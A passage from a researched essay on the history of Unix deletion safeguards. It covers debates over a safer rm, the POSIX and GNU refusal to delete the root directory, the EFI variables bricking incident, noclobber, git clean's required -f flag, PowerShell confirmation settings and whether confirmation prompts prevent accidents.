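DEC's VMS and TOPS-20 went further and kept old versions of files. Eric Raymond explains in *File Deletion Is Forever*, a section of The Art of Unix Programming, that these systems renamed the existing file with a version number whenever someone deleted it or opened it for writing. Only an explicit command to remove a numbered version erased any data. This also protected files from being overwritten, which a trash folder doesn't do. If a student types `cp draft thesis` when `thesis` already exists, Unix overwrites the old thesis, and it never reaches the trash because nobody deleted it. VMS would keep it under its version number.

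The defenders' practical objection was disk space. ROBT (1981), also at MIT, dismissed the safer-`rm` discussion as "drivel" and asked whether people with a disk 99 percent full would have to expunge by hand every six-megabyte file that a crashing Lisp program left behind. This was a serious question in 1981, when the *Production UNIX* administrator could adopt renaming only because the site finally had enough disk space. But the *Handbook* describes a solution, in which the system reclaims the space of deleted files when the disk fills up.

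The *Handbook* is less reliable on how much harm Unix did. It gives no figures for its claim that files are lost more often under Unix than under any other operating system, and its estimate that accidents cost millions of dollars a year is a guess. Its best evidence is the response to a Usenet request for administrators' horror stories, which drew 300 messages in 72 hours, most of them about lost files. The messages show that experienced administrators lost files, but not how often, because people without a story to tell had no reason to reply.

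In his "anti-foreword" to the book, Ritchie called the editors "envious malcontents", borrowing their own phrase, and noted that the systems they missed were dead. He also described the book as a pudding full of "apposite observations, many well-conceived", but he did not discuss deletion.

The editors agreed with their opponents that retrofitting safety makes Unix worse, and concluded that the world should abandon Unix. They reprint a message from the programmer Randal Schwartz, who begged people not to replace `rm` with a "safe" version. He warned that scripts calling it would stop to ask for confirmation, or fill the disk with files they were meant to delete. Users would come to believe that they could undo anything, and an administrator helping at someone's terminal would find that commands didn't work as expected. Schwartz recommended a separate command for people who wanted confirmation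 prompts, as nrh (1981) had done eight years earlier.

Raymond, a Unix advocate writing in 2003, conceded the editors' main point, that doing without file versions had "a not inconsiderable cost in user irritation" when a typo or an unexpected `*` deleted the wrong files. But he did not expect the operating system to change. Unix developers like operations that do what the user says, even if the instruction amounts to "shoot me in the foot", and their instinct is to leave protection to graphical interfaces and applications.

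Raymond's description of Unix developers is probably accurate, but it isn't much of an argument, because he reports an instinct without explaining why the operating system is the wrong place. Nowicki took the same position twenty-two years earlier but, unlike Raymond, hoped that someone would soon supply a common upper layer.

### What they actually disagreed about

Much of the quarrel came from people picturing different users. In *VMesS vs Unix Debate*, Gwyn (1984) wrote that the standard Unix shell was not an appropriate interface for the "man in the street" but worked well for trained operators, and compared its terse commands to mathematical notation. In *fixing rm*, Gwyn (1988) added that what is friendly to one class of user may be "downright hostile" to another. Norman might well have agreed, since by Nowicki's account Norman's paper hinted near the end that the trouble lay in giving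 casual users a systems programmer's interface. Joel Spolsky made the same distinction between programming cultures in a 2003 review of Raymond's book, which Willison (2003), in *Joel on Eric*, summarizes as saying that Unix programmers write for other programmers and Windows programmers write for end users.

The main disagreement about users is whether trained ones need protection too. In *fixing rm*, Chambers (1988) recalled finding `rm` "nice" and "friendly" at first because it carried out commands as given, and resented the checks added since. When a modified `rm` asked for confirmation of `rm aud/*`, Chambers would interrupt it and retype the command with `-f`. Chambers claimed never to have pressed Return on a stray-space error, because the little finger hesitated automatically over a dangerous command. BH, however, had over ten years' experience and had still made errors that opened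 security holes. Matthew Wiener, another contributor to the *Handbook*, had never bothered with a safe `rm` because he did not remove files by mistake. Then he typed `!r`, which repeats the last command beginning with r, and the shell ran `rm -r *` in the wrong directory. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't help Gwyn here, because a mathematician who writes the wrong symbol can cross it out.

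Critics and defenders did not split neatly over which layer of the system should protect users. ROBT, who thought the whole discussion drivel, wrote that an undo operation, if anyone wanted one, belonged in the kernel, "where it is easy to do", and not at user level. The *Handbook* also favored the kernel. Nowicki and Raymond wanted it above the kernel, as did Kamens (1990) in *Protection from "rm*. Kamens wrote a recoverable `delete` package for Project Athena, MIT's campus computing system, and advised sites to teach their users to type that instead of `rm`. Bellovin (1981), in *'rm' and metacharacters*, rejected the view that a system should let people do "any damn-fool thing" to themselves, but opposed letting `rm` inspect the raw command line, because it would make `rm` an exception to the shell's uniform rules and would still miss accidents with characters such as `!` and `>`.

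The trusting attitude was not unique to Unix. BH had grown up with ITS, an MIT system on which "not protecting the user from himself" was "a religion". The *Handbook* lists ITS among the systems its editors considered better than Unix.

The argument for putting recoverable deletion in the kernel is stronger, because every program that deletes a file has to go through the kernel. Agre ran into trouble with Emacs because the protection belonged to only one command. Confirmation prompts belong in the layer above, since the kernel can't detect whether anyone is there to answer.

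The two sides also disagreed about whether to blame users or design for accidents. An FAQ for Unix beginners warned readers that they would someday type `rm * .foo` by accident, and told them to "consider it a rite of passage". The *Handbook* replied that no chainsaw maker could say that about a failed safety catch. Norman likewise blamed design for the loss of Phobos 1, which *Science* magazine had put down to "malignant bad luck". Chambers, by contrast, thought that people who could not handle commands like `rm` should not have access to them.

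Even if the operator is entirely to blame for a stray space, keeping the file for a day may be less trouble than losing it, so deciding who was at fault would not have settled what `rm` should do. The *Production UNIX* administrator argued along these lines that most users knew they had goofed as soon as they pressed Return, and that recovering their files took up the administrator's time, so "why not make it easy for them to get it back themselves?"

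## Why did some Unix defaults become protective while others stayed as they were?

Maintainers of Unix tools have accepted protective defaults when hardly anyone could want the dangerous command and few scripts relied on it. They have rejected defaults that would interrupt ordinary work, usually citing the POSIX standard, old scripts and users' freedom to wrap the tool in a safer one. The best-documented default they accepted blocks `rm -rf /`, which would otherwise delete everything.

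### The committee's technicality

Around 2002, engineers at Sun Microsystems, which made the Unix system Solaris, were swapping horror stories about `rm -rf /` when one of them asked why they didn't fix `rm`. Beck (2004) recalls in *Slash is Safe* that the code was trivial to write, but trouble began when a reviewer wanted the same change in a second copy of `rm`, which Solaris supplied for strict conformance to the standard.

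Sun's standards expert liked the idea of making `rm` refuse to delete `/` but thought it might violate the standards. The Open Group's *The Single UNIX ® Specification, Version 2* (1997) required `rm` to refuse to delete `.` (the current directory) and `..` (the one above it). Neither that text nor the 2001 edition of POSIX made an exception for `/`, so a strictly conforming `rm` had to try to delete it.

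On 11 March 2003 Beck sent a defect report to the Austin Group, the committee that maintains POSIX. The question-and-answer page *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete* reproduces the report, which was about scripts and not typing errors. One of its examples was this line:

`rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2`

The shell replaces each name after a dollar sign with a stored value. If the script never set either value, the shell puts nothing in their place and runs `rm -rf /`. Beck argued that there was "no plausible circumstance" in which anybody wanted this. Sun had already seen a script do something similar. *Notes from the leading edge* (nix, 2006) quotes the title of a Solaris bug report in which installing a patch ran `rm -rf /` with administrator privileges.

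Beck expected quick agreement, but more than one committee member replied that the standard was fine and that `/` deserved no special treatment. Sun won them over with a technicality. It pointed out that removing `/` recursively would eventually mean trying to remove `.` and `..`, which `rm` already had to refuse, and that Sun's `rm` only detected this in advance.

The argument is strained, because the old rule covered names the user gives `rm`, not those it finds inside a directory. Beck probably knew this, since the essay describes beating the committee "at their own game". In Beck's account, though, nobody defended a use for `rm -rf /`. The committee accepted the new wording in May 2003, and it entered POSIX in 2008. Solaris 10 already rejected the command with the message "rm of / is not allowed".

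### "What next?"

When a FreeBSD developer added the same refusal in October 2004, the commit message jokingly called it a test of how flame-proof the developer's underwear was. Losh (2004), in *cvs commit*, demanded its removal, calling the refusal "insane behavior" and arguing that a standard can permit it without requiring it. FreeBSD kept the change but switched it off in strict POSIX mode. POSIX required the refusal by the time bapt (2015), in *protecting against rm -rf / is now POSIXLY_CORRECT*, extended it to that mode.

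The same week, someone on a mailing list for NetBSD, a related system, asked whether to copy Solaris. In the thread, *forbidding rm -rf /*, Christos Zoulas asked whether they would forbid `cd / && rm -rf *` next, and Waddell (2004) sarcastically suggested child-proofing the whole system. Soda (2004) also asked about `rm -rf *` typed in the root directory. Because the shell expands the `*`, `rm` receives `bin`, `etc`, `usr` and so on, not `/` itself.

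Soda had found a real gap, which GNU's `rm` still has. But a check that misses some accidents is still worth having if it inconveniences almost nobody. The more serious worry was that each safeguard would set a precedent for the next. Hohenstein made this argument in *Comment 25 for bug 174283* against adding the refusal to Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, and as proof noted that someone in the same discussion had cited Solaris.

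He was right that the Solaris change helped spread `rm`'s refusal to delete `/`. The change has led to little else, and GNU has turned down most later requests for a more careful `rm`.

### GNU changes its default

GNU `rm` had an option to refuse to delete `/` well before refusal became the default. *Complete provension of rm'ing / without direct forced argument?* (Brady, 2016) dates `--preserve-root` and `--no-preserve-root` to version 5.1.0 of coreutils, GNU's package of basic tools, released on 21 December 2003. But `rm` still deleted `/` unless the operator added `--preserve-root`. According to the manual, this default might change, and there were very few legitimate reasons to delete `/`. A footnote asked anyone who knew of one to write in.

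On 31 August 2006, Eggert (2006) reported in *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX* that the latest draft of the standard required `rm` to refuse to remove `/`. Eggert preferred that behaviour anyway because it avoided common errors, and proposed it as the default for `rm` but not for `chmod`, `chown` or `chgrp`. Jim Meyering (2006) agreed and added that the timing suited the release schedule. Eggert installed the change on 2 September 2006, and GNU released it in version 6.2. GNU adopted this default about two years before the finished standard required it, and has kept it since.

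Some users took longer to hear of the safeguard. Ubuntu users were still asking for it in December 2007 in Launchpad's *rm does not preserve root by default*, presumably because their release contained an older `rm`. In June 2016, Brady told someone who proposed a new flag, `--delete-root-filesystem`, that `rm` already worked that way.

Labushev's *recent updates* (2014) shows that GNU's `rm` now responds to `rm -rf /` with the warning "it is dangerous to operate recursively on '/'" and a second line naming the override. GNU added the override itself. The current standard from The Open Group (2024) requires `rm` to print an error and "do nothing more" with the root directory, and lists no flag that changes this.

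In October 2016 a user named Mohammed Sadiq noticed that `rm` accepted `--n` in place of the full override, `--no-preserve-root`, because GNU tools accept a shortened flag if only one flag begins that way. Somebody could trick a novice into typing the short form. The shell might also pass `rm` the name of a file called `--n`, which `rm` would read as the flag. If the same command contained a stray `/`, the safeguard would not stop the deletion.

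Sadiq suggested adding a second flag with almost the same name, so that every shortened form would match both and `rm` would reject it as ambiguous. Brady (2016), in *Add '--no-preserve-roots' flag to 'rm' for better safety*, was only "60:40" in favour. Brady wrote that the safeguard was mainly there to catch an accidental space, and that a malicious person could disguise the command in other ways. GNU (2016) made the change anyway, in a patch adding four lines to the program. Anyone who wants to erase the whole tree must now type all eighteen characters of the original flag, but the change doesn't affect other users.

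### Requests that failed

In 2010 an Ubuntu user called typo proposed, in *use "-I" option for "rm" command by default*, that `rm` behave as if every command included `-I`, and so ask once before deleting several files or a whole directory. Scripts that needed to run without the question would have to add a flag. An Ubuntu maintainer declined because POSIX dictates the default, thousands of scripts rely on it, and people who want the protection can set up an alias, a personal shortcut that adds `-I`.

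The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Beck had already persuaded the committee to change POSIX. The maintainer acknowledged this possibility, writing that the default could not change "unless POSIX itself changes it". But Beck could argue that nobody wants to delete `/`, whereas people delete four files or a whole folder on purpose every day. The committee had hesitated even over `/`, so it would hardly have agreed to make users confirm each of these routine deletions.

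Scripts are a stronger argument against making `rm` ask for confirmation by default. A script containing `rm -r build`, if started from a terminal, would have stopped and waited for an answer, possibly with nobody watching. Somebody would have had to find and edit every such script. Scripts that used `rm -rf` would presumably have kept working, since `-f` turns prompts off, but for the same reason the new default would not have protected people who type `rm -rf` out of habit.

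GNU gives similar answers in *Coreutils*, its list of rejected requests. It turns down extra prompts around `--no-preserve-root` because they "would not significantly improve security", and a "smarter" `rm` because `-I` already exists. It recommends aliases and wrapper scripts for anyone who wants different defaults.

The most detailed refusal came in August 2010, when Dan Hipschman offered GNU a version of `rm` with an optional list of precious files. It would check the list before deleting anything and ask about each match, even if the user had typed `-f`. Blake (2010), in *A more forgiving rm*, was "roughly 70-30 against". `rm` would have to go through the directories twice, once to look for listed files and once to delete, and files could change in between. The list also wouldn't stop other programs from deleting or moving the files, so Blake called it "a false sense of security". The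 kernel could already mark a file immutable, which stops programs from changing or deleting it until someone removes the mark. Blake encouraged Hipschman to keep using the modified `rm` privately.

Phil Agre had the same difficulty with Emacs, and it is an argument against any protection that exists only in `rm`, including its refusal to delete `/`. But that refusal took little code and required nothing from the user, while Hipschman's list needed maintenance and a new set of rules.

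On 25 September 2023, Chia (2023) asked GNU in *Feature Request* to remove the short flag `-f` and keep only `--force`. Chia wrote that people type `-f` from muscle memory and that the longer word would create "a deliberate pause". No maintainer's reply appears in the thread, and `rm` still accepts `-f`. The reasons maintainers gave for refusing other requests also apply here. POSIX requires `-f`, and many scripts use it so that `rm` will run without prompting for confirmation.

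Chia's proposal would also have prevented few accidents. Even without `-f`, `rm -r` deletes files without asking if the user has permission to change them. Someone who types `rm -r thesis *` instead of `rm -r thesis*` loses those files with or without `-f`.

Compatibility with old scripts can also keep a cautious default in place. In 2017 L. A. Walsh asked GNU to let `rm -r .` empty the current directory again, believing that it once had. Eric Blake traced the refusal in GNU's code to 1998, and Paul Eggert found the same rule in the first POSIX standard for `rm`, from 1992. Whatever `rm` should ideally do, Eggert thought only a new flag could allow the deletion, because there was "too much dead weight of history". Much of what `rm` does today therefore depends on which behaviour the standard fixed first.

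### Deleting the firmware

In early 2016 the owner of an MSI laptop ran `rm -rf --no-preserve-root /`, and the machine would no longer start, according to a report passed on in *Systemd at work* (Wim, 2016). The owner had typed the override and must have expected to lose every file, but had no reason to think that deleting files would disable the hardware.

A computer's firmware is the built-in program that tests the hardware and then starts the operating system. On modern PCs it keeps settings in small records called variables. Linux presents these as files in `/sys/firmware/efi/efivars`, so a command that deletes every file also deletes the variables. Well-made firmware recreates the ones it needs, but on some laptops the manufacturer had stored data in variables that the firmware needed to start and could not recreate.

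People disagreed about whose fault this was. Many blamed systemd, the program that sets up most Linux systems as they start, because it made the directory writable. According to mark, a poster on a CentOS mailing list, systemd developer Lennart Poettering replied that some tools needed to write to the directory and that root, the administrator's account, could already ruin a system by writing directly to the disk. "Root can do anything really," he added. On 2 February Cleaver (2016), in *systemd should mount efivarfs as read-only by default*, asked the Linux distribution Fedora to make the directory read-only. Fedora closed the request in less than two hours because systemd had already declined.

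The comparison with the disk leaves out an important difference. A participant in a later debate at Gentoo, another distribution, pointed out that overwriting a disk may destroy its data but leaves the hardware intact.

Others blamed the design of the file interface. flussence (2016), in *Bricking systems using rm*, noted that Linux already let people delete a variable by writing its name to a special control file, which no ordinary `rm` command would do by accident. Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2024) later took the blame in *tmpfiles footgun, apply directly to the forehead*. He had decided to let people delete the variables with `rm` and had intended the directory to be writable.

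Within an hour of Fedora's refusal, a Red Hat programmer proposed a fix in the kernel. Jones (2016), in *Preventing "rm -rf /sys/firmware/efi/efivars/" from damage*, insisted that the firmware was still defective and needed repair, but wrote that "stopping accidents isn't a bad thing". The kernel would mark the variables immutable by default, except for a list of those known to be reasonably safe to delete. A tool that had to change a protected variable would first remove its immutable mark. In the final version, *efi*, Jones explains that the list names the safe variables because manufacturers can invent their own, so nobody could list all the dangerous ones. On 1 March, Kroah-Hartman (2016), in *efi*, proposed the fix for version 4.4 of the kernel, which was already in use.

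The protection therefore went into the kernel rather than into `rm` or systemd. There it works against every program that might delete the files, and against `rm -rf /*`, which GNU's refusal misses. Blake had recommended the same method to Hipschman. Poettering's principle still holds in a weaker form, since root can delete any variable but has to remove the mark first.

OpenRC, an alternative to systemd, chose the read-only directory that Fedora had turned down. According to Hubbs (2017), in *Mounting efivars read only*, administrators who need to change a variable must make the directory writable and then read-only again afterward. They can also turn the protection off permanently. *grub-efi-arm64*, a Debian bug report from 2021, describes a machine with a read-only directory where automatic upgrades failed because the software that starts Linux could not update its own variables. A read-only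 directory blocks even routine changes, whereas Jones's marks leave the common variables writable.

### "Trust the programmer"

The C programming language, which grew up with Unix, went through a similar change of principle. C does not check whether a program writes past the end of a list in memory, so a faulty program can silently overwrite other data. *Programming Language C* (Keaton, 2020) reproduces the principles that the C standards committee has followed since its first standard. The list headed "the spirit of C" begins with "Trust the programmer" and "Don't prevent the programmer from doing what needs to be done."

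At a meeting in London in June 2007, the C standards committee recorded that "Trust the programmer" was "outdated" as a goal for people who write programs where security or safety is at stake. The committee did not want to disregard the goal altogether, but held that programmers "need the ability to check their work". For the 2011 standard, it also added an item to the spirit of C: "Make support for safety and security demonstrable."

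The newer charter, *The C Standard charter* by Seacord, Łukasiewicz and colleagues, began as a draft in February 2024, according to the change log kept by the committee, WG 14 (2024). It replaces the phrase with a principle called "Allow programming freedom", under which programmers should be able to bypass safety checks "when necessity arises", but the need to do so "should be minimized". The charter also has separate principles for secure programming and for functional safety, which means keeping faults from disabling critical systems.

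So the C committee came to favor a safeguard that the programmer can override, which is close to GNU's position on `/`. Like the maintainers of `rm`, it has been slow to act because it doesn't want to break existing code. Its first principle is that existing code is important, and under the new charter most old programs should still work.

Another of the committee's old rules helps explain why refusals have done better than prompts. The committee tries to avoid "quiet changes", which alter what a working program does without any error message, because a programmer can at least find a change that produces one. When `rm` refuses to delete `/`, it prints an error that identifies the problem. A new prompt in a script that runs overnight may leave the job unfinished with no error message.

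### What the accepted changes share

The refusal to delete `/` and the firmware marks both guard against a total loss, either of every file or of the machine itself. The size of the loss matters partly because it is evidence of what the operator wants. Someone who deletes one folder may well mean to, but almost nobody means to erase a running system or disable a laptop. A tool can therefore block those commands without any information about the operator's purpose, which answers the main argument in the saying attributed to Gwyn. Anyone who does intend the result can use an override.

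Both changes also left nearly all scripts working as before, and this seems to have mattered more than how much damage a mistake could do. `rm` has a flag, `--one-file-system`, that keeps it from crossing into a separate disk or a special area such as the firmware directory, but GNU has left it off by default. If it had been on, the laptop's owner would have erased the main disk but kept a working machine. josh (2016), in *Bricking systems using rm*, thought it probably should be the default, but warned that, unlike the refusal of `/`, it "might actually break real scripts in the wild".

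But these conditions do not guarantee that a tool will change. They seem to hold for `chmod -R` and `chown -R` on `/` about as well as for `rm`, yet GNU still lets both commands run on `/` by default because of POSIX. Beck asked the committee for an exception for `rm` only, and Eggert's 2006 proposal left the other commands unchanged.

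## Can one tool serve both those who want protection and those who do not?

Administrators in the computer science department at the University of Illinois had long worried about `rm *`, which deletes every file in the current directory except hidden ones. They changed `rm` to ask for confirmation before deleting many files. In August 1981, Jerry Wall described the response as "large scale user opposition". The department's system programmer addressed some of the objections by letting each user set an environment string, a short piece of text that the shell passes to every program it starts. `rm` read this string to determine whether the user wished to be "protected from themselves".

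Wall did not record what `rm` did for users who never set the string. Somebody other than those users must have decided whether it prompted them.

Zsh, a popular alternative shell, has a similar prompt. Amm, a user who liked the feature, explained that zsh warns before `rm *` unless the user has set an option called `RM_STAR_SILENT`, so users are protected by default. Zsh can do this because it checks the line before replacing the `*` with file names. But the check is narrow. Someone with more than ten years on Linux told the Zsh mailing list about running `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's whole home directory, and getting no warning because the line contained no `*`. A reply pointed out that a short shell function could add that check, but this helps only people who foresee the accident.

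### An alias and a shell option

To make `rm` ask every time, a user can define an alias by adding this line to the file that their shell reads when it starts:

`alias rm='rm -i'`

Once `rm` is aliased to `rm -i`, a user who types `rm notes.txt` is asked to confirm before the file is deleted. Scripts normally ignore the alias, so they don't stop for an answer, but they aren't protected either. Typing `rm -f notes.txt` cancels the alias's `-i`, so someone who adds `-f` out of habit also loses the protection.

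Users can also destroy a file without running `rm`. The `>` sign sends a command's output to a file, and the shell empties the file first if it already exists. To add to the end of a file, the user must type `>>`, so leaving out one character erases the old contents. The noclobber option makes the shell refuse instead. The Wooledge wiki's *Use of noclobber* gives this example:

`set -o noclobber`
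`ls > list`
`bash: list: cannot overwrite existing file`

The user can still overwrite the file by typing `ls >| list`. Unix Power Tools' *Safe I/O Redirection with noclobber* adds that noclobber also helps people who misspell a file name or forget that the file exists. The override applies to one file at a time, unlike `rm -f`, which suppresses confirmation prompts for every file in the command.

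Noclobber only stops redirection from overwriting files, so `cp draft thesis` still overwrites the thesis. It can also block redirection to an existing empty file, where there is no data to lose. In 1995 Lisa Kowalski of AT&T asked whether the shell had to refuse even in that case, and the POSIX standard was officially interpreted as making no exception for empty files.

### How `git clean` became protective

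Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Its `git clean` command deletes files that Git is not tracking, and Git cannot restore them because it has no copies.

`git clean` originally deleted these files at once. In April 2007, *Add clean.requireForce option, and add -f option to git-clean to override it* (Triplett, 2007) proposed a setting, off by default, that would make the command refuse to run without `-f`. Triplett was thinking of people who keep their home directory in Git, where a careless `git clean` could delete every personal file they had not recorded. Another programmer, Michael Spang, asked why the command shouldn't show a preview instead of refusing. Triplett answered that a long list would make it harder to see that nothing had been deleted, and would take a long time to produce in a large directory.

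Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, turned the setting on for everyone that November. Hamano explained in *clean* (2007) that too many people had typed `git clean` when they meant `make clean`, which by convention deletes only files that a build can recreate. The new default would have broken some of Git's own tests, so Hamano added `-f` to them in six places.

Git's 2026 manual describes four ways to run the command:

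- `git clean` refuses to delete anything.
- `git clean -n` lists the files it would delete.
- `git clean -i` shows the list and lets the operator choose from it.
- `git clean -f` deletes the files.

Users who prefer the old behaviour, where `git clean` deleted files without a flag, can set `clean.requireForce` to false. Everyone else must type `-f` each time they want to delete files without going through the interactive menu (`-i`). Requiring the flag protects people who type `git clean` by accident, but not people who mean to clean and are wrong about what the directory contains. The preview (`-n`) is more useful to them, but they have to think to run it.

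In 2011 Jiang Xin proposed extending the protection to `git clean -fdx`, which also deletes untracked directories and files the project tells Git to ignore. Hamano (2011) replied in *Use clean.requireforce to protect untracked files*, "Don't add -x without thinking, then." He had protected people who typed the wrong command, but expected those who added the flags to mean them.

### PowerShell's threshold

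PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language, lets users choose how serious a command's impact must be before they are prompted to confirm it. The programmer who writes a command declares its impact as Low, Medium or High, and the user sets `$ConfirmPreference` to one of those values or to None. PowerShell prompts for confirmation if the command's impact is at least as high as the user's setting. If the setting is None, it never prompts automatically.

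In *ConfirmPreference*, Snover (2006) gives the examples of removing a mailbox from Microsoft's mail server, which has High impact, and stopping a running program, which has Medium impact. A user whose threshold is Medium has to confirm both, while a user whose threshold is High has to confirm only removing the mailbox. For a single command, the user can add `-Confirm` to get a confirmation prompt or `-Confirm:$false` to suppress it.

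Many commands also accept `-WhatIf`, which gives a preview. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette runs `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` in a folder of three files. PowerShell lists each file it would delete, including `importantfile.txt`.

By default, PowerShell protects users little more than `rm` does. According to Microsoft's *about_Preference_Variables*, the default threshold for automatic confirmation is High and most commands have Medium impact, so automatic prompts are rare. `Remove-Item`, for example, deletes an ordinary file without a prompt.

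Users can change the threshold but not a command's declared impact. *Implementing ShouldProcess For Your Functions* (2018), a guide for people who write PowerShell commands, lists overrating and underrating the impact as common mistakes. Even a careful programmer can declare only one level for each command, so `Remove-Item` has the same declared impact whether it deletes a scratch file or the only copy of a thesis.

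The preview can also fail. Marquette warns that when a function in one script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another, the second function does not inherit the `-WhatIf` setting. Someone who asks for a preview may therefore get a real deletion, which Marquette calls "very dangerous".

### When the protection is missing

The main objection to personal settings is that they don't follow the user everywhere. *How not to delete files*, a chapter of the Ext2fs Undeletion HOWTO, a guide to recovering deleted files on Linux, makes this case against `alias rm='rm -i'`. Sooner or later the user will work on a different machine, in a different shell, or in single-user mode (a minimal mode for repairs), where the alias is missing. A user who expects `rm` to ask before deleting may forget this and name too many files. This mistake is especially dangerous in single-user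 mode, because the operator usually has administrator's privileges.

PowerShell has the same difficulty. When a user runs a command on a remote computer, Microsoft's documentation explains, only the remote computer's settings apply.

A safeguard can also miss an accident in the user's own shell. In Unix Power Tools' *rm and Its Dangers*, one author recalls trying to delete files whose names began with four control characters by typing `rm ????*` as administrator. Each `?` stands for any single character, so the command matched every file with a name of four or more characters. It had deleted about two-thirds of a directory holding the company's business plan before the author noticed, and the last backup was about five months old. An editor adds that some shells guard against `rm * .o`, typed with a stray space, but not against this command, and warns that such safeguards "can become a crutch".

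Users who want protection can also fail to set it up correctly. *Safeguarding your files*, a guide on a Charles University website, tells Bash users to turn on noclobber with `set noclobber`. That command works in the C shell, but Bash only stores the word "noclobber" as an argument and shows no error message. The correct command in Bash is `set -o noclobber`. A user who followed the guide would believe their files were protected when they weren't.

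These cases show that settings can be missing, but not that relying on them makes people careless enough to lose more files overall. Neither the HOWTO nor *Unix Power Tools* offers measurements, and the answer probably depends on where a person works. Suppose a prompt stops one slip in five, and a user makes 95 percent of deletions on a laptop with the alias. Slips on other machines would have to become almost five times as common before the alias did more harm than good. For an administrator who makes only 20 percent of deletions with the alias, the threshold would be an increase of 5 percent. These figures are invented and ignore any added carelessness on the protected machine, but on this estimate the objection seems to apply mainly to people who move between many machines.

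The objection is also about uneven protection. If `rm` asked on every machine, no user would be harmed by expecting a prompt that never came. A default that ships with the tool comes much closer to this than an alias does. `git clean` refuses nearly everywhere because few people have a reason to change that default. A default that only one distributor adopts is less helpful. The HOWTO reports that Red Hat's version of Linux set up the `rm -i` alias for all users, including the administrator, so people who learned Unix there could get into trouble on other systems.

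The HOWTO calls it "slightly better" to use a separate command for recoverable deletion. If that command is missing on another machine, the shell normally prints an error and deletes nothing. This can fail if the other machine uses the same name for a different command, as happened in 1981, when two sites gave the name `del` to opposite commands. The HOWTO still warns that packages for recoverable deletion may make people nonchalant.

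Another of its suggestions protects the file itself. An administrator who kept deleting `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, gave the file a second name in a hidden directory. `rm` removes only the name it is given, so the contents survived and the administrator could restore the first name. This works in every shell, but it doesn't help if someone overwrites the contents.

### How many people add protection?

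The best argument against leaving protection to personal settings is that protective defaults also cover people who never change their settings. A beginner may not know that `rm -i` exists, and many readers of a guide to undeleting files presumably learn about the option only after deleting something they needed.

The most useful evidence on who adds protection comes from Schröder and Cito (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*. They collected 2.2 million alias definitions from shell files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that they had found 94 percent of the relevant files. About 14 percent of the aliases redefined a command to include new default flags. Many of these only changed how the output looked, often by adding colour. But for `rm`, `mv`, `cp` and `ln` (which creates links between files), most of them added `-i` or a variation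 of it.

So people who override these commands' defaults usually make them more cautious. This does not mean that most users want caution, because those who are happy with `rm` have no reason to alias it.

Schröder and Cito's alias counts give a rough upper limit on the share of users who had a safety alias. `rm` appeared about 26,000 times in aliases from some 138,000 repositories, each usually belonging to one person or project. Even if every appearance were a safety alias in a different repository, only 19 percent of the repositories would have one. The true share must be lower, because some repositories define several aliases with `rm` and some of these aliases have nothing to do with safety.

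It is hard to say how this compares with users in general. People who publish their shell settings probably customise more than most, which suggests that safety aliases are rarer elsewhere, but some users get the alias from their system, as on Red Hat, and never publish it. Schröder and Cito warn that people copy aliases without understanding them and that some systems supply them ready-made, so an alias in someone's file isn't always a choice. They removed identical files to reduce this problem, but an edited copy of a distributor's file would still count.

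Publishing settings makes them easier to carry between machines. *An Empirical Study of Dotfiles Repositories Containing User-Specific Configuration Files* (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of developers share their settings on GitHub but still need a reliable way to install them on other machines.

The lack of an alias doesn't show that a user is indifferent to accidents either. *ShellVis* (2026), a study of a tool that runs shell scripts in a sandbox where they cannot change the real files, asked participants how they had protected themselves before. One had put a lot of work into writing "dry run" versions of scripts. Another would try a script on a single file first, or put `echo` before the commands so that the shell printed them instead of running them. All the participants gave the sandbox the highest rating for helpfulness, but they were a small group trying out a new tool,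 so the rating is weak evidence about users in general. Their earlier habits do show that some people who want a preview make one by hand, and a count of aliases misses them.

### Who picks the starting value?

Each of these designs still needs a default, which a programmer chooses and the user can override. By default, zsh prompts for confirmation before running `rm *`, and `git clean` refuses to run, but `>` overwrites files and PowerShell's `Remove-Item` deletes them without a prompt.

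Schröder and Cito suggest that tools could narrow the disagreement by adapting to their surroundings. They point out that `mv` assumes the user has made no mistakes, which they consider much more useful in a script than at a terminal. A tool can detect which one it is running in, as `rm` did in 1973, and ask only when a person is there. But people at a terminal differ on whether they want to be asked, and the tool still needs a default for newcomers who have expressed no preference.

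In *What's cooking in git.git (topics)*, Hamano (2007) personally wanted to remove `git clean` altogether, but wrote that many people calling it bad was not enough reason to do so, because those who are content "tend to be silent". The first step was therefore to make the command refuse to run by default and see whether anyone complained. Hamano expected no complaints, and the Git 1.5.4 release notes told users how to restore the old behaviour.

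A trial like this is a sensible way to find out whether a protective default annoys people, but not whether it saves their files. Someone who types `git clean` by mistake instead of `make clean` sees an error message, types the right command and has no reason to write to Hamano. The trial also carried little risk, because a script that relied on `git clean` would print an error instead of deleting files, and its owner could fix it by adding `-f`.

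## Do confirmation prompts prevent accidents?

Confirmation prompts prevent some accidents, but ordinary prompts, which people see often and answer with one key or click, prevent few. Prompts work better when they are rare, show what the operator is about to lose, and can't be answered by reflex.

### Why the answer is usually yes

The best-known argument against confirmation prompts is that people get so used to clicking OK that they do it before reading the question, and regret it when it is too late. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, summarized this argument in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), but thought there were several arguments against it, especially in the extreme form held by the interface designer Jef Raskin.

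MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a text for a course on interface design, explains that if a program asks for confirmation at every deletion, experts come to expect the question and make the answer part of the procedure. Someone who deletes files all day with `rm -i` will start typing the command, Return, y and Return as a single movement. The prompt then slows every deletion and, according to the course text, prevents no errors.

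Prompts also come at a bad time. Microsoft points out in its guidance for Windows programmers that the user has just asked for the action, so they want it unless they pressed something by accident.

A prompt prevents an accident only if the operator reads it, notices that it conflicts with what they meant or believed, and acts on the conflict. Prompts catch some slips but few mistakes. Norman's example of closing a window showed why: unlike a slip, a mistake usually produces no such conflict.

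Even a slip can get past a confirmation prompt if the operator reads it carelessly. A writer for Salon (2000) wanted to send a memo to a board member from a Pilot, a handheld organizer, but picked "Delete Memo" from the menu instead of "Beam Memo". The Pilot displayed a confirmation prompt. The writer, still thinking about beaming, read it as "Beam current memo?" and clicked OK, even though the box presumably contained the word "delete".

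### Experiments on habituation

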